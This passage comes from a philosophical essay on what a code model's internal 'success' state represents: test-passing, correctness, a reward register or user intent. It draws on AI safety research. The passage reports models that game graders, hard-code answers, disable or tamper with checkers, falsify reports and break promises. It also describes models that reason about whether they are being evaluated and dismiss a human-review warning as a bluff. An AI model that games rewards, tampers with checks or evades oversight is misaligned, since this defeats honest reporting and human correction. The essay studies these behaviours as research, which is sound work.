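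Another way is to count the developers' purposes only where they affected which states survived training. If a developer finds hard-coded answers and repairs the tests, correctness has affected what training reinforces, but merely wishing for correct programs has no such effect. What S represents would then depend not on intention alone but again on what training selected for, with the developers' repairs and rejections counted as part of the selection.

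## Experiments that pull the candidates apart

The five candidates usually occur together in training, so we learn little about what a model is pursuing by watching it train. Researchers have recently built situations in which the candidates conflict. They were mostly studying what motivates models, and none set out to test a theory of content, so applying their results to the five candidates requires a further inference. The results also concern what a model is trying to bring about, so if S is a verdict, they are only indirect evidence about S.

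### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model cares about what its grader rewards, changing its beliefs about the grader should change its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to measure *reward-seeking*, which is letting behaviour depend on what one believes the grader rewards. The grader can be anything that scores the model's output, including a checker.

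They changed the beliefs using *synthetic document finetuning*. A language model writes thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that take some claim for granted, and the researchers train the model under study to predict this text. The documents describe only what someone rewards or prefers, and never show an AI acting on it, because the model might then imitate the behaviour.

Giving a model one new belief about the grader would not be enough to show whether it is pursuing the grader's approval. Suppose it learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, over ordinary loops. If it then writes more comprehensions, it may be pursuing the grader's approval, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. After learning from documents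 that EU law required comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

*Contrastive Synthetic Document Finetuning* deals with this by training two copies of the model on opposite claims. For one copy, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. For the other, the preferences are swapped. The *grader gap* is the difference in behaviour between the copies:

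$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

- $f$ is a behaviour, such as using comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its opposite.
- $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the opposing authority, such as users.
- $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ is how often the first copy does $f$, having learned that the grader prefers $f$ and the other authority prefers $\neg f$.
- $R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$ is how often the second copy does $f$, having learned the reverse.

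A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader more than with the other authority.

Højmark and colleagues tested *checkpoints* of OpenAI's o3, versions saved while the company was training the model for capability and before any safety training. In one test, the model needs a tool to finish a programming task, but it can get access only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool. Of two copies of the model, one had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

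| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For their other results, the researchers usually replace each rate $R$ with its log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, because a rate near 0 or 1 has little room to move. On that scale, the earlier gap is about 0.7 and the late gap is about 4.2. The gap widened similarly on a second test that pressures the model to falsify a report.

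The five candidates predict different results when read as goals. In the table, "coding style" refers to similar experiments on choices that don't affect what a program does, such as single or double quotation marks.

| The model's goal | Coding style | The promise |
|---|---|---|
| A stored 1, or a report of success | follows the grader | breaks it only if the grader rewards finishing |
| Passing the tests | no preference, unless the tests check style | breaks it under either belief |
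| A correct program | no preference | breaks it under either belief |
| What the user or developer wants | follows the opposing authority | breaks it only if the leadership wants the task finished |

The late checkpoint fits the first row best. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise about nine times in ten, even though this left the task unfinished. A model whose only goal was a passing or correct program would have broken the promise anyway. The result does not distinguish register content from checker content, because a grader that approves of something also gives it a higher score. OpenAI's leadership is at best a stand-in for the user whose intent the fifth candidate concerns.

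In broader experiments on coding style, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then gave the copies 14 kinds of programming task. Between the earliest and latest checkpoints, the average gap in the grader's favour almost certainly grew against all three of the other authorities (users, the leadership and an invented EU law). Gaps between those three changed much less. But on programming tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the estimated probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 17%. All of this comes from a single training run.

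The later checkpoint might simply have recalled the documents better. It mentioned them more often in its reasoning, and what it mentioned was nearly always the grader's preference. When the researchers counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still very probably grew. But on the ten tasks they had added to their original four, at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's responses met this condition, so the check has little data behind it.

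Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose loyalties they knew, by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided with the authority it had learned to please. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. But on the other three groups of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to the model, which had favoured the grader from the start and learned to please users less thoroughly than it learned the other loyalties. Even if they are right, a small gap in the grader's favour is poor evidence of whom a model was trained to please, and changes in the gap are more informative.

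One such change came from reward hacking. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks scored by tests, and both had learned to alter the test files. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that hacked. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the hacks, and comprehensions are unrelated to altering test files, so rewarding one kind of cheating seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

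The method assumes that the new beliefs already have a definite content. To conclude that a model follows the grader, we have to assume that its new belief is about the grader, not about users of a certain sort or whatever decides whether it succeeds. Højmark and colleagues expect capable models to have concepts of the grader, the user and the developer, because all three matter to a model's situation. They also admit that the concepts in their documents might not match the model's own, and that heavy reinforcement could widen the mismatch. If pretraining gives these concepts their content, the experiments can use them to investigate a model's goals, but cannot also explain how the concepts got that content.

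### A reward hint against an instruction

It takes less work to put the conflict in the prompt. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a user asks for an even number, but a field in the prompt hints that an odd number will earn the reward. A late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one or OpenAI's released o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a reversed example, in which the user wants a random odd number, the hint favors even numbers, and a late checkpoint answers 4.

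This experiment separates doing what the request specifies from getting a good score. It does not distinguish the register from the checker, because the hint identifies only the answer the grader will reward, and there are no separate tests to pass.

The researchers renamed the field to test whether the model follows any conspicuous hint, on the assumption that it must be there for a reason. The model did not follow the hint when the field was called "cost", "loss" or "evaluation", but followed it more as training went on when the field was called "score" or "grade". So the behaviour depends on what the word means, not just on there being a number in an odd place. The results for "cost" and "loss" are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that minimised cost or loss would also give the even number the user had asked for.

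A model trying to please the user might take the hint as a clue to what the user wanted. The researchers added increasingly emphatic statements that following the hint was unwanted, and even that it would be misaligned. The late checkpoint still followed it some of the time, including when the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning, sometimes concluding that the warning was a bluff. Each time the user spells out what they want, it becomes less plausible to defend intent content by saying that the model misjudged it.

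One weakness of such prompts is that the model can recognise the conflict as a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preferences in the prompt instead of training them in, their o3 checkpoints again sided with the grader, but the late checkpoint did not do so consistently more than the early one. Five further prompt-based tests, including one with odd and even numbers, also gave conflicting results about which checkpoint was more reward-seeking. In a newer model, GPT-5.5, adding one line that hinted at a subtle bug changed grader gaps of 19 and 40 points to −9 and −5. The evidence for the rise in the toy environment would be stronger if similar tests had consistently shown the same rise.

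### Reasoning about graders

The o3 checkpoints often discussed their graders in the reasoning they wrote before answering. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI calls this *metagaming*, which it defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its program.

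Metagaming became more common over o3's capability training, both in tests of ability and in tests of *alignment*, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This increase did not depend on longer reasoning. On the alignment tests, the share of responses stating that the model was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though the model had not trained on such tests. It also searched its environment for a grader more often.

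The earlier argument for proximal content relied on cases where reward and correctness differ, such as wrong programs that earn a reward. But OpenAI found very little successful reward hacking in the training tasks over this period. The model seems to have become more focused on graders without getting much reward for cheating. Working out how a task will be scored may help with many tasks, even when the correct program also scores best.

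The model's behaviour did not always change when it reasoned more about graders. In one test, the model answers a private survey about its plans and must then copy its answers for a safety board that penalises signs of wanting power. Over training, it reasoned more about oversight and reward, but it falsified the copy about as often at the end as at the beginning. A state can evidently represent the grader without having much effect on behaviour.

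The model also came to use "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly for something outside the task that was watching or scoring it. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. This makes it harder to assume that the model's concepts match those in the invented documents. A late checkpoint might have one broad concept that covers the checker, the stored number and anyone who might be watching. If so, asking whether its goal concerns the register or the checker would rely on a distinction that the model doesn't represent.

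Later alignment training had mixed effects. In the test with the falsified report, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Where both fell, OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had changed its aims or had only stopped writing down its metagaming thoughts.

### Internal states that track the grader

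Researchers have to look at a model's activations to find thoughts it does not write down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes such a search in programming tasks. The two are the same network with different safeguards. Anthropic searched a different version of the model and warns that the final one could differ.

The main tool was a *natural language autoencoder*, a system that translates activations into short text descriptions. For each attempt at a task, the researchers translated the activations at 50 random points in the model's text and had a language model search the descriptions for references to a grader. They classified this *grader awareness* as nominal if the model seemed only to register that a grader existed, and as exploitative if it seemed to be considering how the grader would respond to its actions.

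Both nominal and exploitative awareness were more common in tasks that Anthropic had classed as offering more opportunity to exploit a grader, and exploitative awareness occurred almost nowhere else. In these tasks, both increased over training, but nominal awareness increased more. The model hardly ever mentioned the grader in its text. Because the translations can be wrong, the researchers checked them with a second method. They compared the model's activations on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" with its activations on longer versions, such as one in which the assistant will be graded. The difference gives a direction in activation space. Activations from attempts that the first method had marked as grader-aware lay further along such directions.

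The researchers then tested for causes by *steering* the model, which means adding a direction to a network's activations, or subtracting it, while the network is running. When they steered the model away from grader awareness, it less often told users that small decisions were judgement calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions. The model also earned less reward for its conduct, and the drop was largest for the direction that most specifically concerned exploiting a grader. The programs it wrote seemed to change little, although Anthropic did not measure this.

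Grader awareness was low when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work. Rewriting training prompts to look more like real use made the three habits less common and lowered the reward, but reduced grader awareness only modestly, so something else in the prompts must also affect these habits.

So there is a state that seems to track the grader and changes what the model does. It is less clear whether this state meets the theories' conditions for having grader content. On Neander's approach, whatever triggers the state has to come before it, so the state cannot be responding to the grader's rating, which comes later. It presumably responds to features of the prompt that are typical of training tasks, so its content would be something like "this is that sort of task". On Dretske's more permissive notion of indication, the state could indicate that there is a grader, because the prompt and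 the grader have a common cause in the developers who set up both.

Theories based on success provide the best case that the state represents the grader. Announcing that one has followed instructions presumably earned reward only because the grader gave higher scores to such announcements. That scoring would then explain why acting on the state succeeded, as Millikan requires. On Shea's theory, the drop in reward when the state is weakened also supports grader content. But the experiment cannot establish the state's function, because that depends on why the state became established and steering only reveals what it does now. The rise in grader awareness over training is what we would expect if reward had strengthened the state because it helped satisfy the grader, but the state could also have grown as a by-product of something else.

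Even if the state does represent the grader, S need not have checker content. Someone who knows that an examiner will mark her essay can still judge whether its argument is sound without predicting the mark. Also, the graders in the tasks most open to exploitation were mostly language models rating the model's conduct, so extending the result to test suites is a guess.

The meaning of a steering direction is also hard to determine. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes an experiment on the smaller model Qwen3.6-27B, in which researchers built a direction from 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that an automated process would check the answer, and the other that a person would evaluate it. Steering towards automated grading made the model more ruthless in several tests. Steering towards human grading made it more likely to give a good answer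 that would score badly under a stated grading rule.

A commenter pointed out that the pairs differed in the grading standard as well as the kind of grader, because the automated grader checked whether an answer was correct while the human one judged its overall quality. The commenter built separate directions for the kind of grader and for the standard, and found that the original direction was roughly an even mixture of the two. On a measure of reward hacking, steering towards a machine grader gave 23 and steering towards a human one gave 12. The direction for the standard made little difference to this measure (15 towards correctness and 18 towards quality), but it had more effect on whether the model would let someone die in an invented scenario.

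A direction that seemed to concern only the grader was therefore partly about correctness, which lies near the other end of the chain. Anthropic's directions could be similarly mixed, because its longer phrases mention training and exploitation as well as grading. These experiments also need controls. Anthropic included a direction made from two unrelated sentences about a train. The commenter used a random direction, which changed the rates of harmful choices by tens of percentage points at the higher strength.

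The researchers who studied Qwen doubt that the model was thinking about graders. Their best guess is that training left it with a collection of habits that different kinds of prompts trigger. Another commenter replied that the contrastive experiments are evidence of something more coherent, at least in larger models. That seems right for o3, because habits triggered by how a prompt looks would not explain why two copies of a model respond to the same prompt in opposite ways after learning opposite things about the grader.

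### Hacks that carry over to new tasks

A model might also have learned just one trick, which we can test by moving it to a task where it could use a different one. In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle with editable files, Khalifa and colleagues could calculate exactly whether a model had solved the puzzle, regardless of the checker's result. This let them identify every wrong answer that earned the reward.

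They then gave three of their trained models HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with up to three tests visible for each problem and the rest hidden. They measured what share of the programs that passed the visible tests did so by cheating. For one model, the share rose from 4% before any of this training to 41% after it, and for another it rose from 3% to 38%. For the third, it was 3% after the model had imitated the example solutions and 17% after reinforcement learning.

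The models had mostly learned to disable the check in the puzzles, but in HumanEval they hard-coded answers to the visible tests instead. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models carried over a disposition to exploit the reward rather than a particular technique.

If one goal lies behind both hacks, this result separates test content from checker content. A program that hard-codes the answers returns the required outputs on the visible tests. Disabling the check leaves the original requirement unmet and produces only a report of success. So a goal of passing the tests explains hard-coding the answers but not disabling the check, while a goal of getting a report of success explains both. A goal about the register would explain them equally well.

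But the models may have no such goal. They could have learned a general readiness to take shortcuts, or two separate habits. One result counts against separate habits. When the researchers lowered the reward for cheating on the puzzles, one model's rate of cheating on HumanEval fell from 38% to as little as 15%, even though they had never penalized hard-coding.

The rates are shares of the programs that passed, so they can also rise because a model solves fewer problems honestly. Suppose a model solves 96 problems honestly and hard-codes four, so that 4% of its passes are cheats. If it then loses the ability to solve 90 of the 96, the share rises to 40% even though the number of cheats is the same. Some models did get worse at the puzzles as they learned to cheat. This could explain part of the rise on HumanEval, though it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

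Countdown-Code also directly compares models trained with the same reward. When the researchers removed the few cheats from the example solutions and repeated the training, the model that had previously cheated the most now hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles. Both runs rewarded disabling the check, but only the model whose example solutions included cheats did it often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

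### Tampering with the reward itself

None of these experiments shows whether a model represents the checker's report or the reward number in the register. Testing this would require a model to change the reward without changing the report, as a fault did in the last of the median cases.

The experiment closest to this is from 2024, when Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, then gave them a task in which they could edit the code that defined their own reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that the models sometimes rewrote this code without having been trained to, though in fewer than 1% of cases. Training them not to game the earlier tasks did not eliminate the behaviour, and neither did training them to be harmless. The review calls the series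 of tasks artificial and expresses doubt that it shows what models would do in more natural conditions.

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) points out that the files the models edited played no part in their actual training, so editing them could not change the number that the training algorithm read. As with the frog and the pellet, whether a model made a mistake depends on what it was trying to do. If its goal was to raise the number used in training, it failed and was mistaken about what the file did, but if its goal was to raise whatever number the file produced, it succeeded.

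Some newer experiments concern the checker. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model can edit the software that evaluates its programs during reinforcement learning, and it learns to replace the real checks with ones that always pass. The tampering that the Qwen Team found also involves the checker. When such tampering works, the checker reports success and the register holds a 1, so a model with either goal would have reason to try it.

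Rare tampering is weak evidence against register content. A model whose goal is a stored 1 has no reason to tamper if writing a good program is easier or if it predicts that tampering would be detected. We would need to measure how often models tamper when tampering is easy, unlikely to be detected and the only way to get the reward.

### What behaviour can reveal about content

Behaviour can count against a candidate content only if we make assumptions about the model's other states. For example, the late o3 checkpoint kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This is evidence against a goal of passing the tests if the model knew that keeping the promise would leave the task unfinished, and against a goal of doing what the developers want if it believed the documents about OpenAI's leadership. Someone who favours intent content could reply that the model trusted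 what it had learned about the grader more than unusual memos about which quotation marks the leadership preferred.

Højmark and colleagues looked into this by asking checkpoints how realistic the documents seemed. The late checkpoint rated them slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the drop was about the same for every authority. This makes the reply less plausible but doesn't refute it, since a model's ratings of documents may not match how much it relies on them. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an agent that keeps its goal but acquires a false belief about what its developers want, and this agent is difficult to rule out for the same reason. Each new experiment can exclude some combinations of goal and belief, but it cannot test a goal on its own.

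It is similarly hard to tell why a model wants the grader's approval. It might want approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid being changed by further training. The grader gap does not distinguish these motives, and someone who had studied o3's reasoning at the end of its capability training concluded, in a comment on the toy environment, that "we can't tell what it is". The distinction matters less for what the model's states represent than for safety, because both kinds of model would need a state that represents what the grader rewards.

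These experiments do not test S as a verdict. To do that, researchers would first have to find a state that precedes submission and affects it. They could then show the model the median program `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]` and vary what it is told about how the program will be used. If S disappeared when the model was told that the tests now included a list of even length, but not when it was told that the user's own lists had even length, S would be tracking the tests. If S disappeared whenever the model detected the fault, whether or not any test would catch it, S would be tracking correctness.

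If S stayed active because the model had not detected the fault, S could still represent correctness and be wrong in this case. The model's behavior after it detects the fault would then be informative. If it repairs a program that has already passed all its tests, it is treating its earlier verdict as a mistake, but there was no mistake if S represented only that the program passes the tests. This evidence also depends on the model's goals, because it might repair the program to please a user who would otherwise complain.

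There may be differences in content that no experiment on a finished model could detect. For example, the two imagined laboratories, one rewarding passing and the other correctness, would have identical models with different histories, and steering would affect both models in the same way. Researchers can recover part of such a history by comparing checkpoints or by repeating the training with a few examples removed. If a state's content depends on what the state was selected for, they would also need a record of which programs earned rewards, why they did, and which states preceded them.

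## The view that no single content is picked out

If no experiment on a finished model can show whether S represents passing or correctness, then either S represents one of them and nobody can find out which, or there is no fact about which one it represents.

Suppose S is active when the model is about to submit the faulty median program, and an engineer asks whether S is mistaken. If S represents something definite and she just doesn't know what, her question has an answer, and she could look for it in the training records or check whether S disappears when the model notices the fault. If there is no fact about what S represents, even a complete record of every weight, activation and reward would not settle the question. She could still say that the program passes the tests and is not correct, and that would leave nothing out. She could also train a new model on tests that include even-length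 lists. This would not reveal what S represented in the old model, but it might give the new model a state with a more definite content.

Similarly, a birth certificate settles a stranger's age, but counting a balding man's hairs doesn't settle whether he is bald.

The argument from agreement does not show that there is no fact about what S represents, since a theory could still appeal to something in the model's history besides the rewards. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, calls a theory of content indeterminate if some representation meets the theory's conditions for having two or more contents. Indeterminacy might be a defect in the theory or an accurate description of the representation. Most of the literature on the frog assumes it is a defect.

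### Philosophers who accept indeterminacy

Daniel Dennett regards the indeterminacy of the frog's state as unproblematic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His best-known example is a part in an American drinks machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. Someone then moves the machine to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, coins of the same size, weight and metal. Whether the state is now mistaken depends on what the machine's owners want it to detect, and nothing inside the machine could settle this. Dennett thinks the same is true of animals and people, except that natural selection takes the place of the owners.

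For code, this means S could be mistaken in one job and not in another. Suppose a company switches the model from writing software to writing programs that slip past weak tests, so that its reviewers can learn to spot them. The faulty median program is now what the company wants. If S was a false verdict before, it would apparently now be a true one, even though the network has not changed.

Dennett's critics object to the idea that having thoughts depends on a stance that other people can choose whether to adopt. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett says their objections have often been intemperate. He also distinguishes Dennett's view from W. V. Quine's broader thesis that nothing settles how to translate one language into another. Thoughts might lack precise contents even if Quine were wrong about language.

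Papineau, in *Teleosemántica e Indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of a paper from 1998, accepted indeterminacy only for simple creatures. Fodor, Millikan and Neander each wanted a theory to give the frog's state a different content, and he suspected that they shared no firm intuition because there was no fact of the matter. In his view, a state has a definite content only in a creature with beliefs and desires. The frog, as philosophers usually describe it, is what he called a "simpleton", a creature in which a given stimulus always produces the same behaviour. By contrast, how a person acts on her belief that a bar sells beer depends on her desires. She goes to the bar if she wants beer and might stay away if she is trying to give it up.

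This suggests a test for S. If S always leads the model to submit, the model is a simpleton in this respect. But suppose a teacher asks for a program with a bug for students to find, and S leads the model to keep editing until S disappears. S would then serve different goals in different tasks, as a belief does. A model that writes one program and stops may never have had to use S this way, but a coding agent that sometimes repairs programs and sometimes deliberately breaks them probably has.

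Papineau had already begun to doubt the requirement before he dropped it in 2016, when he offered an account that gives the frog's state a definite content too. In *Is Representation Rife?*, he suggests that the frog's state might mean "fly" to the system that catches prey, "stomach-filler" to the larger system that also swallows it, and "nutrient source" to the still larger one that digests it. He asks whether definite content is such a great virtue, and recommends that anyone who allows several contents always specify the system. On this approach, S might mean "this will pass" to a system made up of the model and the checker, and "this is correct" to a larger one that includes the people who run the program.

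He adds in a footnote that this also applies to beliefs. A belief about a possible sexual partner would become a belief about a possible co-parent if we treated it as part of a larger system for conceiving children. This weakens the 1998 view, since having beliefs and desires makes content definite only if we have already decided to ignore the larger systems they belong to.

### Bergman's comparison with vagueness

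Bergman takes up Papineau's point about the disagreement over the frog. People expect the content of an animal's state to explain the animal's behaviour, which favours "food", and to match what the animal can tell apart, which favours "small, dark, moving thing". Neither expectation seems mistaken, and there is no neutral way to rank them. He concludes that the frog's state has several contents, and that different theorists have noticed different ones.

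Bergman answers the worry that this would make content meaningless by arguing that some indeterminacy is harmless. The philosopher Saul Kripke described a harmful kind. If a word's meaning depended only on going on "in the same way" as before, anything a speaker said next could count as the same in some respect, so nothing would be ruled out. A vague word such as "bald" has borderline cases, but it still rules some uses out, since nobody can correctly apply it to a man with a full head of hair. Bergman thinks the frog's state is limited in a similar way, because only conditions that helped ancestral frogs succeed are candidates for its content, and these fall roughly in order from "low" to "high". A talking frog that heard a sentence indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark thing over there" could still decide what to do.

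S meets some of Bergman's conditions. For example, its history excludes "the program begins with a comment", because comments made no difference to passing. In his 2024 paper, he also requires the candidates to complement rather than contradict one another, so that each can be part of a fuller description. The five candidates do not contradict one another, since all of them are true of a correct median function that does what the user wanted.

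The comparison with vagueness is much weaker when the candidate contents differ on clear cases. Two people who use "tall" with thresholds of 179.9 and 180 centimetres will disagree only about a few borderline cases. The program `xs[0]` with a tampered checker is plainly wrong and plainly gets a report of success, so it is not a borderline case of a correct program. The only doubt is which of these facts bears on S.

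The counts for the code model's state are also less evenly balanced than those for the frog. The table compares the earlier count for the frog with the same count for the state that preceded all six passing programs in the batch of ten.

| State | Content | Share of occurrences that were accurate | Average payoff when accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frog's | small, dark, moving thing | 100% | 8.9 |
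| The frog's | fly | 90% | 10 |
| The code model's | the program will pass | 100% | 1 |
| The code model's | the program is correct | 67% | 1 |

The frog lost a little each time it snapped at mud, but the model earned the same reward for a wrong program that passed the tests as for a correct one. So interpreting the model's state as "correct" makes it less reliable without making it more valuable, whereas interpreting the frog's state as "fly" makes up for lower reliability with higher value. That trade-off would return if we measured value by how useful the programs are to people, but the training algorithm did not measure that.

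Bergman no longer relies on the comparison. If "tall" had many precise contents, there would have to be a sharp boundary between the thresholds that count among them and those that don't, and there seems to be no such boundary. He now prefers Millikan's account, on which a vague word works as long as the thing described is usefully close to a clear example, and "usefully close" is itself vague. It is unclear whether any particular threshold for "tall" qualifies, whereas the problem with the frog is that both "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" clearly do. He still believes that the frog's state has several contents, but thinks the argument for this cannot rely on vagueness.

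### What changes when the tests are removed

Suppose users give the trained model requests with no tests attached. S still occurs before the faulty median program, because the network computes S from the text, which has not changed. Someone who thinks S means "this would pass tests of the usual kind" will call it accurate, and someone who thinks it means "this is correct" will call it mistaken, but both expect the model to submit the program. Likewise, the frog snaps at the pellet whether or not we say the pellet has fooled it.

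Goals are different, and Bergman leaves them out of his argument. A model whose goal is to write correct programs has a reason to handle even-length lists even if nobody will check, while a model whose goal is only to pass tests has no such reason unless it suspects hidden tests. The two goals can also conflict. If a test wrongly requires 7 for [9, 7, 8], no program can both pass and be correct. The model will submit one program or the other, and a goal that was indeterminate between the two would not help it choose. Its choices across many such cases would reflect a fact about the model that researchers can investigate, though their results also depend on what the model believes. So not knowing a capable model's goal looks more like ignorance than indeterminacy.

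Verdicts about content can also become more definite. Bergman imagines a frog that learns not to snap at small dark things after hearing the pop of a BB gun. If its state meant "small, dark, moving thing", the frog would have learned to withhold a true representation, which is a strange way to describe an animal that has got better at feeding itself. It makes more sense to say the state was about food all along. He argues that a state's content becomes definite when many kinds of evidence can produce the state and many kinds of behaviour can use it. He therefore thinks that accepting indeterminacy in frogs doesn't commit anyone to accepting it in human beliefs.

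The code model could learn in the same way. Suppose developers add an even-length test and the model stops producing S for the faulty median program. If S had meant "this returns 2, 5 and 8 on the three lists", the model would have learned to stop producing S where it was true, which counts against this narrow version of test content. But the model has become better at recognising both passing programs and correct ones, so the lesson doesn't favour passing or correctness as the content of S. If a faulty test instead failed correct programs and the model learned not to produce S for them, Bergman's reasoning would suggest that S had been about passing all along. However, Peter Schulte pointed out to Bergman that a state's content might simply change when the animal learns.

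So the claim that there is no fact about S is most plausible for a small model that writes one program and stops and least plausible for an agent that reasons about its work and uses its verdicts in many ways.

### Different contents for different explanations

A *pluralist* holds that S has more than one content, each useful for explaining something different. Test content could explain the training, where the algorithm strengthened S when it came before the two wrong programs because those programs passed. Correctness content could explain skill on new tasks. If 80 of the 100 programs that follow S work properly for users who supplied no tests, it helps to know that S goes with correctness.

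Collier gives the toad's state two contents, "worm-shaped" and "prey", and argues that this is different from having the single content "worm-shaped or prey". He imagines a place where all prey is brown, and a variety of toad that responds to brown things instead of worm-shaped ones. The two varieties catch equally many prey, but if detecting brown takes more energy, natural selection will favour the toads that detect shape. Responding to shape therefore adds something to fitness beyond what catching prey adds. Collier also notes that "some guests came" conveys both that at least one came and that not all did, yet nobody concludes that "some" has no definite meaning.

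For S, correctness would have to contribute something beyond passing. In a single task it might not, since a hard-coded program earns the same reward as a correct one. Over thousands of tasks it probably does, because learning to write correct programs is simpler than learning a separate trick for each suite. Correctness would then have the same role as the worm's shape, since the model would pass by writing correct programs. This supports giving S both contents, but less strongly if the model finds a trick that works on every suite.

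Whether pluralism answers the original question depends on why someone is asking it. If an engineer wants to know whether S is mistaken about the faulty median program, a pluralist can tell her that S is accurate as a verdict about passing and inaccurate as a verdict about correctness, and that answer seems complete. But if she wants to know whether the model will repair the fault after detecting it, it doesn't help to list the contents and say that each has its uses, because she needs to know which of them guides what the model does next.

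### Whether content then depends on who is describing it

Fodor's complaint about the frog has some force here. If S is about tests when we explain the training and about correctness when we explain the model's skill, its content seems to depend on our interests. If the contents of our own thoughts also depend on someone else's interests, the explanation has no starting point.

Bergman replies that our interests don't create any of the contents. Ancestral frogs succeeded by catching small dark things and by catching food, whether or not anyone described them. We choose only which of these facts to call "the content". He borrows from the philosopher Frances Egan, who thinks that scientists attribute contents because it helps their research, not because they are describing something real. Bergman agrees that the attributions are convenient but insists that there is something real behind them,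 which has several parts. Papineau's contents are similarly relative to a system but don't depend on anyone's interests, just as a passenger has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, whatever anyone's interests are.

This seems to answer Fodor, though it works better for Bergman and Papineau than for Dennett, who thinks even the content of human thoughts is a matter of interpretation. It also depends on Bergman's claim that human thoughts have definite contents, because otherwise it would be hard to say what anyone had chosen to call "the content".

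One problem with this reply is that the more contents a state has, the more easily it can be accurate about something. Bergman admits that his basic theory also allows the frog's state to represent an image on the frog's retina, which almost everyone finds implausible, and he leaves open whether to accept this or adopt a stricter theory. S might likewise represent a pattern in the program's text. It would then nearly always be accurate in some respect, and calling it mistaken would mean little unless we said in which respect. Bergman accepts that accuracy becomes a matter of degree. Since most philosophers think that truth is all or nothing, he suggests that a representation's accuracy may not be the same as truth.

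### What "we can't tell what it is" means

One researcher wrote of o3 that "we can't tell what it is", in reply to people who had concluded that it simply wanted reward. Researchers usually test whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else by giving it a chance to reveal its aims honestly. This did not work with o3, because almost any such test set off long reasoning about what the testers wanted it to think, and the results fitted nearly any interpretation.

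This claim is only about what we don't know. One method failed to identify the content, but a better one might succeed. The researcher's worry also makes sense only if there is something to find out, since a model that pursues reward for its own sake could behave very differently after training from one that pursues it to gain power.

The researcher allowed that a model might be hard to classify because it doesn't fit the existing categories cleanly, and not just because the techniques are too weak. That is closer to saying that there is no fact, but doesn't go that far. The word "parent" doesn't distinguish mothers from fathers, yet its meaning is definite. Similarly, if o3 had a single broad concept of whatever was scoring it, there would still be a fact about what its goal was, even though the goal would not distinguish the checker from the register. Researchers could look for such a concept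 by telling the model that the checker's report and the stored reward will differ, and seeing whether it treats them as two things or one.
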